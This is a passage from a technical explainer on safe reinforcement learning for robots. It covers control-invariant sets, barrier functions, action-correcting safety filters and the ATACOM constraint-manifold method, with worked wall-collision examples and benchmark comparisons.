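The safe set in the wall example is not control invariant, because at $x = 1.0$ m with any speed towards the wall, every action takes the robot past the limit. The feasible set is control invariant, because the robot always has an action that keeps it in the set. If it is approaching the wall, it can brake fully, which leaves $p$ unchanged. If it stops partway through a step, continued braking moves it slightly away from the wall, which is also safe. If it is already stationary or moving away, it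 can use zero acceleration.

In general, a robot in the feasible set can always stay in it. If the actions $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ keep the robot safe from $s_0$, then $a_1, a_2, \dots$ keep it safe from $s_1$, so $s_1$ is also feasible. The feasible set is therefore control-invariant. It is also the largest control-invariant set within the safe set, because a robot in any such set can stay there forever, which makes every state in it feasible.

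Now consider a filter that enforces a set $\mathcal{S}$. It uses a model $\hat{f}$ to predict the next state and passes an action only if $\hat{f}(s_t, a) \in \mathcal{S}$. If the proposed action fails, the filter substitutes one that passes, if there is one. Suppose that:

1. $\mathcal{S}$ is control invariant and contains only safe states;
2. the robot starts in $\mathcal{S}$;
3. the model is exact, so $\hat{f} = f$.

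Then the constraint holds at every step of the trajectory. The robot is in $\mathcal{S}$ at step 0 by assumption. If it is in $\mathcal{S}$ at step $t$, control invariance ensures that at least one permitted action keeps it there, so the filter can find an action that passes. Because the model is exact, the robot reaches the predicted state in $\mathcal{S}$ at step $t+1$. By induction, it is in $\mathcal{S}$ at every step. Since $\mathcal{S}$ contains only safe states, $k(s_t) \le 0$ for all $t$.

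The proof makes no assumption about how the policy chooses its actions. The guarantee therefore covers an untrained policy's nearly random commands as well as a trained policy's commands, which safe exploration requires.

The filter still predicts only 20 ms ahead, but it now requires the predicted stopping point, rather than the predicted position, to be at most 1.0 m. If the robot starts at 0.6 m and the policy keeps commanding 1 m/s, the filter passes seven commands, which bring the robot to 0.74 m with a stopping point of 0.99 m. One more step at that speed would move the stopping point to 1.01 m, so the filter replaces the next command with a deceleration of at least about 1 m/s². From then on, it makes the robot brake hard enough to stop before the wall. It first intervenes with 26 cm left, whereas the position check allowed the robot to continue until it was 1 cm away.

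An engineer can choose a smaller control-invariant set, but the filter will then intervene more often. For example, planning for a deceleration of only 1 m/s² also gives a control-invariant set, but it makes a robot moving at 1 m/s start braking half a metre from the wall. The set of states in which the robot stands still in front of the wall is control invariant too, but a filter that enforced it would never let the robot move. Control barrier functions are a common way to describe a control-invariant set and enforce it step by step.

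### What happens when a premise fails

The position check in the opening example failed because the set it enforced was not control invariant. The violation occurred even though the model was exact and the robot started inside the set.

Combining constraints can also destroy control invariance. Suppose the robot must also keep moving towards the wall at 0.5 m/s or more, as an aircraft must fly fast enough to stay in the air. The filter can enforce either constraint alone, by holding the robot's speed or by braking before the wall. It can't keep enforcing both, because a robot that never slows below 0.5 m/s eventually reaches the wall from any distance, and within two seconds from a metre away. No state is therefore feasible. Finding a control-invariant set for each constraint separately is not enough for a task like air hockey, where the arm must satisfy 21 constraints at once.

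A measurement error is enough to break the requirement that the set contain only safe states. Suppose the wall is at 1.0 m, but an engineer believes it is at 1.1 m and enforces $p \le 1.1$. This set is control invariant, so the filter will always find an action that passes, but it will let the robot hit the wall without rejecting a single command.

If the robot starts outside the enforced set, the induction has no base case. At 0.9 m and 1 m/s, no action passes a filter with the correct condition $p \le 1$, even at the first step. The filter detects the problem earlier than the position check, which fails at the sixth command, but too late to prevent the collision. Full braking is still the best response because it lowers the impact speed from 1 m/s to 0.77 m/s. During training, a robot starts many thousands of attempts, often from randomly chosen states, and the engineer has to make sure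 that every starting state is in the enforced set. If the enforced set is smaller than the feasible set, a robot that starts outside the enforced set may still be able to avoid a violation, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

The induction can fail when the model is wrong. Suppose worn brakes deliver only 1.6 m/s² while the filter's model uses 2 m/s². At 0.75 m and 1 m/s, the robot is exactly on the boundary of the enforced set, and the filter commands full braking. One step later, the robot is moving at 0.968 m/s instead of the predicted 0.960 m/s, and its calculated stopping point is 1.004 m, 4 mm past the wall. The robot is now outside the set, and no action passes the filter. It hits the wall at 0.45 m/s.

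The remedy is to require the set to be *robustly* control invariant, which means that from every state in it, the robot can stay inside despite any disturbance within a stated range. Schoellig and colleagues treat model error and outside forces as one such disturbance. Derajić lets the disturbance depend on the robot's current action but not on future ones, because a guarantee that holds in this case also holds when the disturbance depends on less information. For the worn brakes, the engineer can plan for a deceleration of 1.6 m/s², so that a robot moving at 1 m/s begins braking at 0.69 m instead of 0.75 m. The induction then works as before, provided the real brakes are never weaker than that.

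Incomplete knowledge of the surroundings has the same effect as an inexact model. Fraichard and Asama applied their concept of inevitable collision states to robots with limited sensors in places that may contain unexpected obstacles. *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (2018) states that a policy is guaranteed safe only if no action takes the robot into an inevitable collision state with respect to any part of the environment it has not yet observed. A robot that can see only 20 cm ahead must therefore be able to stop within 20 cm, which limits the robot in the example to 0.89 m/s even in an empty corridor.

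### Recursive feasibility

A safety check has *recursive feasibility* if, whenever it can be passed now, it can also be passed at every later step. This property corresponds to control invariance, which applies to sets of states. Unlike the position check, a filter that enforces a control-invariant set with an exact model has recursive feasibility, because every action that passes leads to a state where another action will pass.

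The policy usually chooses among the permitted actions for their reward, so a guarantee about later states must hold for every permitted action. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses two terms to make this explicit. A state is *initially feasible* if at least one policy can meet the constraint that the controller imposes there. An initially feasible state is also *endlessly feasible* if all later states are initially feasible, whichever permitted policy the controller follows at each step.

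By this standard, no state is endlessly feasible under the position check. Even a robot that starts a metre from the wall can accelerate towards it, pass every check on the way and end up unable to stop in time. Its starting state was feasible because it could have stayed where it was, but the check also allowed actions that made a collision unavoidable.

Recursive feasibility alone does not guarantee safety. A check that permits everything is recursively feasible, and so is the check with the wall misplaced at 1.1 m. Safety also requires that the enforced set contain only safe states and that the check can be passed at the start.

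The idea is especially important for controllers that plan several steps ahead and replan at every step. Such a controller may find a safe plan at one step and none at the next, because the new plan extends one step further. Derajić describes the standard solution, which requires each plan to end in a control-invariant set of safe states. At the next step, the controller can drop the action it just took, keep the rest of the old plan and add an action that keeps the system in that set. It therefore always has an acceptable plan, as long as the model is accurate.

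This argument assumes that the constraints stay the same. Suppose the robot is at 0.75 m, moving at 1 m/s, when a new sensor reading places the wall at 0.95 m instead of 1.0 m. The sets for the old and new wall positions are both control invariant, but the robot is only in the old one. To be in the new set at this speed, it would have to be at 0.70 m or less. Derajić points out that when the set changes between steps, it is no longer enough for each set to be invariant, and successive sets must also be compatible. A robot that discovers its surroundings as it moves faces this problem with every new observation.

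### The same controller with two different constraints

In 2024, Günster and colleagues directly tested the importance of invariance, using ATACOM on a simulated air hockey robot. The robot's arm had three joints and received acceleration commands, so it faced the same difficulty as the robot in front of the wall. For example, a joint 0.05 radians from its limit and approaching it at 1 radian per second must decelerate at 10 rad/s² or more to stop in time.

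The arm had to hit a puck into the opposite goal while keeping its mallet off the sides of the table and its joints within their position and speed limits. The cost at each step was the size of the largest violation, or zero if there was none. Günster and colleagues ran ATACOM with two predefined constraints, one forward invariant and one not, and compared both with unconstrained soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm. They report results over 25 random seeds. The methods based on soft actor-critic whose settings they list trained for a million control steps.

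With the non-invariant constraint, ATACOM performed much like unconstrained learning in both reward and cost. Günster and colleagues attribute this to the constraint, saying that a poorly defined one cannot ensure safety. They benchmark their own method, which learns its constraint from data, against ATACOM with the invariant constraint. They report that their method performed nearly as well, with few violations.

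The comparison between the two versions of ATACOM is good evidence that a step-level mechanism can be almost useless when it enforces the wrong set, because the versions differed only in the constraint that the researchers supplied. The size of the effect is less clear. The paper shows the results as learning curves without a table of final costs, and it does not give the formulas of the two constraints, so a reader cannot tell how far the non-invariant one was from being invariant. It also does not claim that the invariant version had no violations. The cost is a single maximum over joint angles, joint speeds and distances, so its absolute value is hard to interpret.

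The task may also have affected the comparison. The best way to score keeps the mallet within the table's boundaries, so a robot trying only to score tends to become safer as it improves. Günster and colleagues say that satisfying the constraints is harder early in training than at the end. If the best-scoring behaviour broke the constraint, a robot trained without constraints would keep violating it, and the difference between the two versions of ATACOM might be larger or smaller.

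SafeLayerTD3, another method in the same study, had a similar problem. It learns a constraint from recorded data and uses it to correct each action. On the air hockey task, it earned about as much reward as ATACOM with a learned long-term constraint, but it had trouble keeping the arm safe. Günster and colleagues explain that the method fails when the constraint it learns does not itself ensure long-term safety.

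## Filters that correct each proposed action

SafeLayerTD3 follows a common pattern. The policy proposes an action $a_\pi$, and a filter then sends the robot the nearest action that meets some condition:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - a_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the condition on } a .$$

The filter doesn't need to know how the policy arrived at its proposal, so engineers can attach it to any learning algorithm.

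### The safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, set out to let a robot or a data-centre cooling system learn without ever violating a constraint. Their filter, the *safety layer*, predicts the constraint function one step ahead with a model that is linear in the action:

$$k(s_{t+1}) \approx k(s_t) + g(s_t)^{\top} a_t .$$

A neural network takes the state and outputs $g(s)$, a vector whose entries measure how strongly each component of the action raises the constraint function. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers train the network on recorded transitions $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ to minimise the squared prediction error. They used 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and ten hidden neurons were enough.

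The condition is that the predicted value be at most zero. Because the prediction is linear, the permitted actions all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the shortest way across it runs along $g$. This gives a closed form:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{k(s) + g(s)^{\top} a_\pi}{g(s)^{\top} g(s)}\right\}, \qquad a^* = a_\pi - \lambda\, g(s) .$$

Suppose $k(s) = -0.02$, $g(s) = (0.03, 0.04)$ and the policy proposes $(1, 1)$. The predicted value is $-0.02 + 0.07 = 0.05$, which violates the constraint. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.05/0.0025 = 20$ and the corrected action $(0.4, 0.2)$, whose predicted value is zero.

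With several constraints, the safety layer computes $\lambda$ for each and applies only the largest correction. This is correct if at most one constraint is *active*, meaning that it limits the corrected action. In a corner, a correction away from one wall may push the robot into the other. Dalal and colleagues report no trouble with corners in their tests, and they suggest treating the distance to the nearer of two walls as a single constraint. The formula also ignores motor limits, so the corrected action can require more force than the motors can produce.

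### Why the safety layer looks only one step ahead

Dalal and colleagues built their model on single transitions, which are informative whoever chose the action. Such a model can learn from the years of records that real plants often have from human operators and old software, even though nobody can write down their behaviour as a policy. The outcome ten steps ahead, by contrast, also depends on the next nine actions, and therefore on the policy.

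They concede that the goal may be unattainable in general, because some actions have long-term effects. But they argue that correcting one or a few actions is enough for cooling systems, vehicles and robot arms if the limits leave some slack.

The model predicts no change when the action is zero. This is reasonable if the action is a velocity. If the action is a force, however, a robot gliding towards a wall keeps moving at zero force, and the prediction omits this motion. The layer then intervenes only when the robot has almost reached the limit, so it depends heavily on the slack to stop the robot in time. With a 5 cm margin, the robot from the earlier wall example can stop in time only from speeds of up to about 0.45 m/s.

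Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks. The policy set the velocity of a ball in two of them and the thrust of a spaceship in the other two. The researchers tightened the limits by 0.1 on each side of the ball's one-unit-wide region and by 0.05 at the spaceship's walls. With the layer, they counted no violations in ten training runs per task. When they used penalties in the reward instead, many violations remained at all six widths of the penalised zone that they tried. On the spaceship tasks, only the policy with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

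The result shows that one-step correction can work when the walls are fixed, damping slows the robot, and the margin suits its speed, but it doesn't establish a trajectory-level guarantee. The count also excludes data collection, when episodes of random actions ran until the time limit or a violation.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* $h(s)$ is positive inside a chosen set of states, zero on its edge and negative outside, so its sign is opposite to that of $k$. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

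$$\dot h(s, a) \ge -\alpha\, h(s) ,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ under action $a$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (The general definition allows any increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero.) Well inside the set, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge, it may not fall at all. The function is a *valid* barrier if at least one permitted action satisfies the condition at every state in the set.

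For a controller that acts in steps, the corresponding condition is

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge \rho\, h(s_t), \qquad 0 \le \rho \le 1 .$$

The robot may thus lose at most a fraction $1-\rho$ of its remaining margin in one step. With $\rho = 0$, the next state only has to lie in the set, which is the kind of test the safety layer applies. With $\rho = 1$, the robot must not lose any margin.

Many robots obey equations of motion in which the action enters linearly, $\dot s = F(s) + G(s)\,a$. The filter then solves

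$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\; \lVert a - a_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(s)^{\top}\big(F(s) + G(s)\,a\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(s) ,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions that the motors can carry out. If the motor limits are simple bounds, this is a *quadratic program*, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which a computer can solve within a control step. Without motor limits, it reduces to a projection like that of the safety layer. The discrete condition is harder to handle. As Schoellig and colleagues note, it can produce a nonconvex problem, in which a solver may settle on an action that is not the nearest.

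Suppose a robot moves along a line towards a wall at $x = 1$ m and can set its velocity $v$ directly. Its distance to the wall is $h = 1 - x$, so $\dot h = -v$ and the barrier condition becomes $v \le \alpha(1-x)$. The table compares this limit, for $\alpha = 2$ per second, with a check that requires only the robot's position 20 ms later to be safe.

| Distance to the wall (m) | Highest speed under the barrier (m/s) | Highest speed under the one-step position check (m/s) |
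|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 25 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy keeps outputting full speed, the filter slows the robot so that its remaining distance to the wall halves about every 0.35 seconds, and the robot never reaches the wall.

A valid barrier turns this one-step test into a trajectory-level guarantee. If every action passes the discrete condition, then $h(s_1) \ge \rho h(s_0)$, $h(s_2) \ge \rho^2 h(s_0)$, and in general

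$$h(s_t) \ge \rho^t\, h(s_0) \ge 0 .$$

Validity ensures that some action always passes, which makes the set control invariant. The robot therefore never leaves the set, as long as the other premises from the wall example hold.

### Barriers that demand more than the motors can deliver

Engineers often choose a distance as the barrier because it is easy to measure and differentiate. The robot in the table above can change its speed instantly. If the action is an acceleration instead, $h = 1 - x$ still changes at the rate $-v$, which doesn't contain the action. When the robot is 10 cm from the wall and moving toward it at 1 m/s, the condition requires $-1 \ge -0.2$, which is false, and no command can change that at this instant.

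One remedy is to build the speed limit into the barrier, for instance $h = 2(1-x) - v$. Its rate of change is $-2v - a$, which the filter can now influence through the acceleration $a$. This barrier is valid if acceleration is unlimited, but not if the robot can brake at no more than 2 m/s². A robot on the edge of the safe set must decelerate at $2v$, which exceeds that limit at speeds above 1 m/s. Two metres from the wall, for example, the barrier permits 4 m/s, but the robot needs four metres to stop from that speed and hits the wall at 2.8 m/s even under full braking.

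A smaller constant makes the robot safer but slower. With a constant of 1.4 instead of 2, the barrier is valid within one metre of the wall, but at half a metre it limits the robot to 0.7 m/s, although the robot could stop in time from 1.4 m/s.

Using the stopping point $p$ from the wall example avoids this loss. For a robot moving towards the wall, the barrier is then $h = 1 - p$. It is valid because full braking leaves $h$ unchanged and so satisfies the condition at every state in the set. The filter also intervenes gradually. At 1 m/s and with $\alpha = 2$, it forbids further acceleration once the stopping point is 50 cm from the wall, requires a deceleration of 1 m/s² at 25 cm, and requires full braking only when the stopping point is at the wall.

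This barrier is easy to find because the robot moves along a line towards a fixed wall. Schoellig and colleagues write that valid barrier functions are generally hard to construct for nonlinear systems, and that the available ones usually cover only part of the largest possible safe set. *Predictive filters* avoid constructing a barrier function by searching for an escape route before allowing an action.

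Uncertainty about the robot can leave a filter without a solution even when the barrier is valid. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that must satisfy the barrier condition for every model that fits the data collected so far. With little data, these models can differ so much that no action satisfies the condition for all of them. In that case, the algorithm applies the action with the highest optimistic estimate of $\dot h$, measures the result and updates the model.

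If the filter collects data often enough, it provably finds a solution again, with a chosen probability, before the robot reaches the edge of the set. The proof assumes that the real robot always has an action that satisfies the condition with some margin. The method can therefore compensate for unknown dynamics, but the engineer still has to supply a valid barrier.

### Comparative tests

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, compared the safety layer with four other methods on six simulated tasks. The Lagrangian method and feasible actor-critic penalize violations during training. Recovery RL trains a second policy that takes over when the estimated risk is too high. The fourth, the *unrolling safety layer* (USL), is their own. They ran each method five times. The table gives the percentage of steps on which the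 trained policies violated the constraint.

| Task | No constraint | Safety layer | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | Feasible actor-critic | USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 15.1 | 27.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Cart with pole, limit on angular speed | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| Quadrotor, flight boundary | 48.4 | 18.8 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Point robot, hazard zones | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
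| Robot arm, pushing past an obstacle | 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Car, collisions and road edge | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The four-legged robot also broke the speed limit during its roughly 500,000 training steps. At the reported rates, it did so on about 313,000 steps without a constraint, 40,000 with the safety layer and 3,000 with USL.

The safety layer did far worse here than in its original tests. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the linear model and call the single-step correction "myopic". But their set-up also put the safety layer at a disadvantage, because they gave every method a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, to avoid tailoring costs to each task. The safety layer was designed for quantities that change gradually, such as a distance. When the cost stays at 0 until a violation happens, the linear model has almost nothing to predict the violation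 from, so the comparison can't show how much of the failure comes from looking only one step ahead.

USL also corrects each action, but it does so to limit predicted future violations. It learns an estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ of their discounted number and requires $Q_c(s,a) \le 0.1$. During training, a penalty teaches the policy to meet this limit. During operation, the filter adjusts the proposed action in up to 20 small steps, stopping once the estimate meets the limit. On the speed-limit task, the violation rate was 0.6% with both the penalty and the filter, 5.1% with only the penalty and 38.9% with only the filter. A filter of this kind may fail to find a safe action when the policy's proposals are far from one.

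On the task with hazard zones, however, USL earned less than half the reward of the safety layer. The filter also relies on a learned estimate, so its low violation rates are empirical and not guaranteed. Some of the published numbers may be unreliable. The safety layer and the Lagrangian method have identical averages and error margins for the robot arm, which may be a copying error, and a second table lists the unconstrained quadrotor at 24.2% instead of 48.4%.

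A later benchmark, *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), uses the same underlying learning algorithm and network size for eight methods, including the safety layer and USL. This makes it easier to attribute a difference in safety to the safety mechanism.

### Removing the filter after training

A filter can prevent the policy from learning to be safe. If the policy steers the robot toward an obstacle and the filter turns it aside, there is no collision, so the policy receives no penalty that would change the action it proposes next time.

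In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. They trained one policy with a barrier filter, one with an extra penalty, one with both (CBF-RL), and one with neither, then tested all four in 1,000 random layouts. The penalty grew with the violation of the barrier condition and with the distance between the proposed action and the filter's corrected action.

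| Training | Success with the filter on | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty (CBF-RL) | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When tested without the filter, the policy that had trained with the filter alone did worse than the policy that had trained without one. A likely reason is that the basic reward already penalized collisions. The unfiltered policy collided and learned from the penalty, whereas the filtered policy rarely incurred it.

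Most of the improvement without the filter came from the extra penalty. Adding the filter to the penalty raised success by 0.8 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in 1,000 layouts. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the gap widened to 4.1 points (91.7% against 87.6%). The filter helped more clearly during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up learning.

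They then used CBF-RL to train a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation, and ran the policy on the physical robot without a filter. The barrier for obstacles was the distance to the nearest one, and the barrier for stairs was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot walked around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high. With a policy that lacked the barrier terms, the robot caught its feet on the stairs and stumbled.

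These demonstrations show that the behaviour can carry over to hardware, but not how reliably, because Yang and colleagues give no number of trials or failure rate for the physical robot. Their theorem bounds the loss of margin for a point that can set its velocity instantly and whose controller satisfies the barrier condition everywhere. A walking humanoid cannot change its velocity instantly, and nobody has shown that the trained network satisfies the condition at every state. In the simulated tests, the unfiltered policy failed in 73 of 1,000 layouts.

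### Learning from violations that did not happen

Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, make the policy learn from the violations that the filter prevented. Their method, S-3PO, uses a safety index $\phi(s)$, which is at most zero in the states that the filter protects. At each step, a simulator predicts the results of both the proposed action $a$ and the corrected action $a^*$. The difference is the *imaginary cost*:

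$$\Delta\phi = \phi\big(f(s,a)\big) - \phi\big(f(s,a^*)\big) .$$

The robot carries out the corrected action, but the learning algorithm uses SCPO's method to limit the highest imaginary cost in the episode. The simulator is needed only during training.

Sun and colleagues prove that, from a given safe starting state, a policy has zero imaginary cost with the filter on exactly when it commits no violations with the filter off. If the filter never has to intervene, the trajectories with and without it are identical. The proof requires deterministic dynamics, an exact model, and zero imaginary cost on every trajectory, whereas the algorithm is designed only to bring the expected imaginary cost to zero. After a single intervention, the equivalence no longer holds, because without the filter the robot would have entered a state that it may never have encountered in training.

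The experiments used simulated tasks like those used to test SCPO. The table below gives the cost per episode at the end of training, averaged over two runs. All columns except the last show tests without the filter.

| Task | Trained without a filter | Trained behind a filter only | S-3PO | S-3PO with the filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 4 hazards | 0.262 | 0.071 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
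| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0.521 | 0.087 | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 3.155 | 0.691 | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| Three-link swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.384 | 0.260 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Four-legged robot, 1 hazard | 0.356 | 0.383 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-legged robot, 1 hazard | 0.240 | 0.354 | 0.344 | 0.267 |

When Sun and colleagues removed the filter, S-3PO still committed almost no violations on most tasks. With eight pillars, the S-3PO policy triggered the filter on about 2% of steps, compared with 35% for a policy trained with the filter but without the imaginary cost. It also earned about 22% less reward than the unconstrained policy.

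The two-legged robot is the clear exception. The filter itself failed there, since the cost was no lower than without any protection. The filter's guarantee assumes a vanishingly short time step, at most one critical obstacle at a time, and a robot that can produce any acceleration within set bounds, which a walking robot probably can't. The claim of zero violations during training is also too strong for the eight-pillar task, where the average cost over all of training was 0.0002 per step, or roughly 1,200 steps of contact in 6 million.

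To guarantee safety without a filter, an engineer would have to prove that the policy's own actions satisfy a valid barrier condition at every state in the protected set. Keeping the filter avoids that proof, and the extra computation can be small. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the safety layer raised the time per action from 0.5 to 0.8 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues nevertheless removed theirs, because on a real humanoid the filter would have to rely on noisy estimates of where the robot and the obstacles are.

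## Restricting the controller to actions along the constraint surface

ATACOM redefines the policy's action space so that every action corresponds to a safe command as long as the method's assumptions hold, whereas a filter corrects an unsafe action after the policy has proposed it. The 2021 Robohub article illustrates the idea with a sphere, where a point on the surface stays on it if its velocity is always tangent to the sphere. ATACOM applies the same principle to the constraint surface. The derivation below follows the version that Liu and colleagues analysed in 2024.

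### From constraints to a surface

ATACOM assumes the same kind of dynamics as the barrier filter, $\dot s = F(s) + G(s)\,a$. The drift $F(s)$ is how the state changes when the command $a$ is zero, and $G(s)$ describes the effect of the command.

The condition $k(s) \le 0$ describes a region. To turn it into a surface, ATACOM adds a *slack variable* $\mu \ge 0$, which measures the remaining margin:

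$$c(s, \mu) = k(s) + \mu = 0 .$$

If $k(s) = -0.3$, the slack is 0.3. If $k(s)$ is positive, the equation has no solution, because the slack cannot be negative. With $K$ constraints there are $K$ slack variables, and the constraint manifold is the set of pairs $(s, \mu)$ that satisfy all $K$ equations. Each safe state corresponds to exactly one point on the manifold and unsafe states correspond to none, so staying on the manifold is the same as staying safe.

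ATACOM then treats the slack as if it were another moving part of the robot, with its own command $w$:

$$\dot\mu = \alpha(\mu)\, w .$$

The function $\alpha(\mu)$ is zero at $\mu = 0$ and increases with $\mu$, so the slack changes more slowly as it approaches zero. Liu and colleagues prove that a slack that starts above zero never reaches zero in finite time, provided $w$ stays within fixed bounds. With $\alpha(\mu) = \mu$ and $w \ge -1$, for example, the slack loses at most 63% of its value per second.

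The original method used a quadratic slack, $k(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2 = 0$, which gives each safe state two slack values, one positive and one negative. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* points out that the same policy output moves the robot towards the boundary for one value and away from it for the other. The policy doesn't observe the slack, so it cannot learn which will happen. Later versions give each safe state a single slack value.

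For the robot to stay on the surface, $c$ must not change. Let $J_k$ be the matrix of partial derivatives of the constraint functions, and $A(\mu)$ the diagonal matrix with the values $\alpha(\mu_i)$. The condition is

$$\dot c = J_k F + J_k G\, a + A(\mu)\, w = 0 .$$

The term $\psi = J_k F$ is the *constraint drift*, the rate at which the constraint functions change if the robot does nothing. Collecting the two commands into one vector, with $J_u = [\,J_k G \;\; A(\mu)\,]$, gives

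$$\psi + J_u \begin{bmatrix} a \\ w \end{bmatrix} = 0 .$$

For a robot with $U$ inputs, these $K$ equations have $U + K$ unknowns. If the equations are independent, $U$ degrees of freedom remain, so the policy can still output one number per input.

### The three terms of the controller

The controller is a general solution of this equation plus a correction:

$$\begin{bmatrix} a \\ w \end{bmatrix} = -J_u^{\dagger}\psi \;-\; \lambda J_u^{\dagger} c \;+\; B_u u .$$

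Here $u$ is the policy's output and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The pseudoinverse $J_u^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest command that solves the equations. The columns of $B_u$ span the directions that leave $c$ unchanged, so $J_u B_u = 0$.

The term $-J_u^{\dagger}\psi$ is *drift compensation*. Suppose a conveyor belt carries a robot towards a boundary at 0.3 m/s and $\alpha(\mu) = \mu$. The compensating command is then $-0.3/(1+\mu^2)$. At a distance of one metre it is $-0.15$ m/s, so the robot still drifts forward at 0.15 m/s and uses up slack. At 10 cm it is $-0.297$ m/s, and at the boundary it cancels the belt's motion.

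The *contraction* term, $-\lambda J_u^{\dagger} c$, is zero while the robot is on the surface and pushes it back if it leaves. With $\lambda = 10$ per second, a robot that has overshot a boundary by 5 cm starts moving back at 0.5 m/s, and the violation falls to 5 mm in about 0.23 seconds. Exact continuous motion would never need this term, but real controllers act in steps, and small errors would accumulate without it.

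The *tangential* term $B_u u$ applies the policy's action $u$ only in directions along the constraint surface. Because $J_u B_u = 0$, no value of $u$ can change $c$, whether it comes from a trained policy or from random exploration.

### What the program computes at each step

At each control step, the program

1. reads the state $s$ and draws $u$ from the policy;
2. sets each slack to $\mu_i = \max\{-k_i(s),\, \text{tol}\}$, where the tolerance is $10^{-6}$ in most of the experiments;
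3. computes $J_k G$, $A(\mu)$ and the drift $\psi$;
4. computes the basis $B_u$ and the error $c = k(s) + \mu$;
5. evaluates the controller and sends $a$ to the robot.

The program recalculates the slack from the current state at each step instead of carrying it over, and it never uses $w$. In a safe state, the recalculated slack makes $c$ zero, so contraction stays off until the margin falls below the tolerance.

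Standard routines for step 4 return a valid basis, but the basis can change abruptly between neighbouring states, so an output that moved the robot left in one state may move it right in the next. Liu and colleagues make the basis vary smoothly by rotating it to match the robot's own command axes as closely as possible. Learning depends on this smoothness, because a policy can hardly improve if the effects of its outputs keep changing. The rotation does not affect safety, since any valid basis would keep the robot on the surface.

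They also clip the drift, replacing $\psi_i$ with $\max\{\psi_i, 0\}$, so the controller compensates only for drift towards a boundary. Without clipping, it would also counteract a belt that was carrying the robot away from the boundary.

After the step, the learning algorithm stores $u$, not $a$, together with the reward and the next state. The policy therefore learns as if ATACOM were part of the robot's physics. This avoids the problem of filters hiding the results of bad proposals. However, Yang and colleagues could remove their barrier filter after training, and an engineer can't do the same with ATACOM. A policy may have learned to output 1 near a boundary because ATACOM turns that into a speed of 0.1. Without ATACOM, the same output would drive the robot toward the boundary at full speed.

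### How the slack scales an action

The simplest case is a robot on a line that sets its own velocity, $\dot s = a$, and must keep $s \le 0$. There is no drift. The matrix $J_u$ is $[\,1 \;\; \alpha(\mu)\,]$, and the basis, turned so that a positive output means forward, is

$$B_u = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha(\mu)^2}} \begin{bmatrix} \alpha(\mu) \\ -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{\alpha(\mu)}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha(\mu)^2}}\; u .$$

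With $\alpha(\mu) = \mu$, a unit action moves the robot at about 0.71 units per second when it is 1 unit from the boundary and at about 0.10 units per second when it is 0.1 units away. If the policy keeps outputting a unit action toward the boundary, the robot takes 2.5 seconds to travel between these two points. Each further tenfold reduction in distance takes another 2.3 seconds, so the robot never reaches the boundary.

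Liu and colleagues mostly use an exponential function, $\alpha(\mu) = e^{\beta\mu} - 1$. The table gives the robot's speed towards the boundary for a unit action.

| Distance to the boundary | $\alpha = \mu$ | Exponential, $\beta = 1$ | Exponential, $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.864 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.864 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.105 |

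The constant $\beta$ sets the distance at which the slowdown begins. A large $\beta$ leaves most actions unchanged, but the robot has to brake within a short distance, which requires a higher control frequency. A large $\beta$ also makes the matrix $J_u$ numerically difficult to invert.

In two dimensions, ATACOM scales only the part of the action that points towards or away from an obstacle. Suppose a robot 0.1 units from a wall tries to move diagonally into it, at 0.71 along the wall and 0.71 towards it. With $\alpha(\mu) = \mu$, its speed towards the wall drops to 0.07 but its speed along the wall stays the same, so it slides along the wall.

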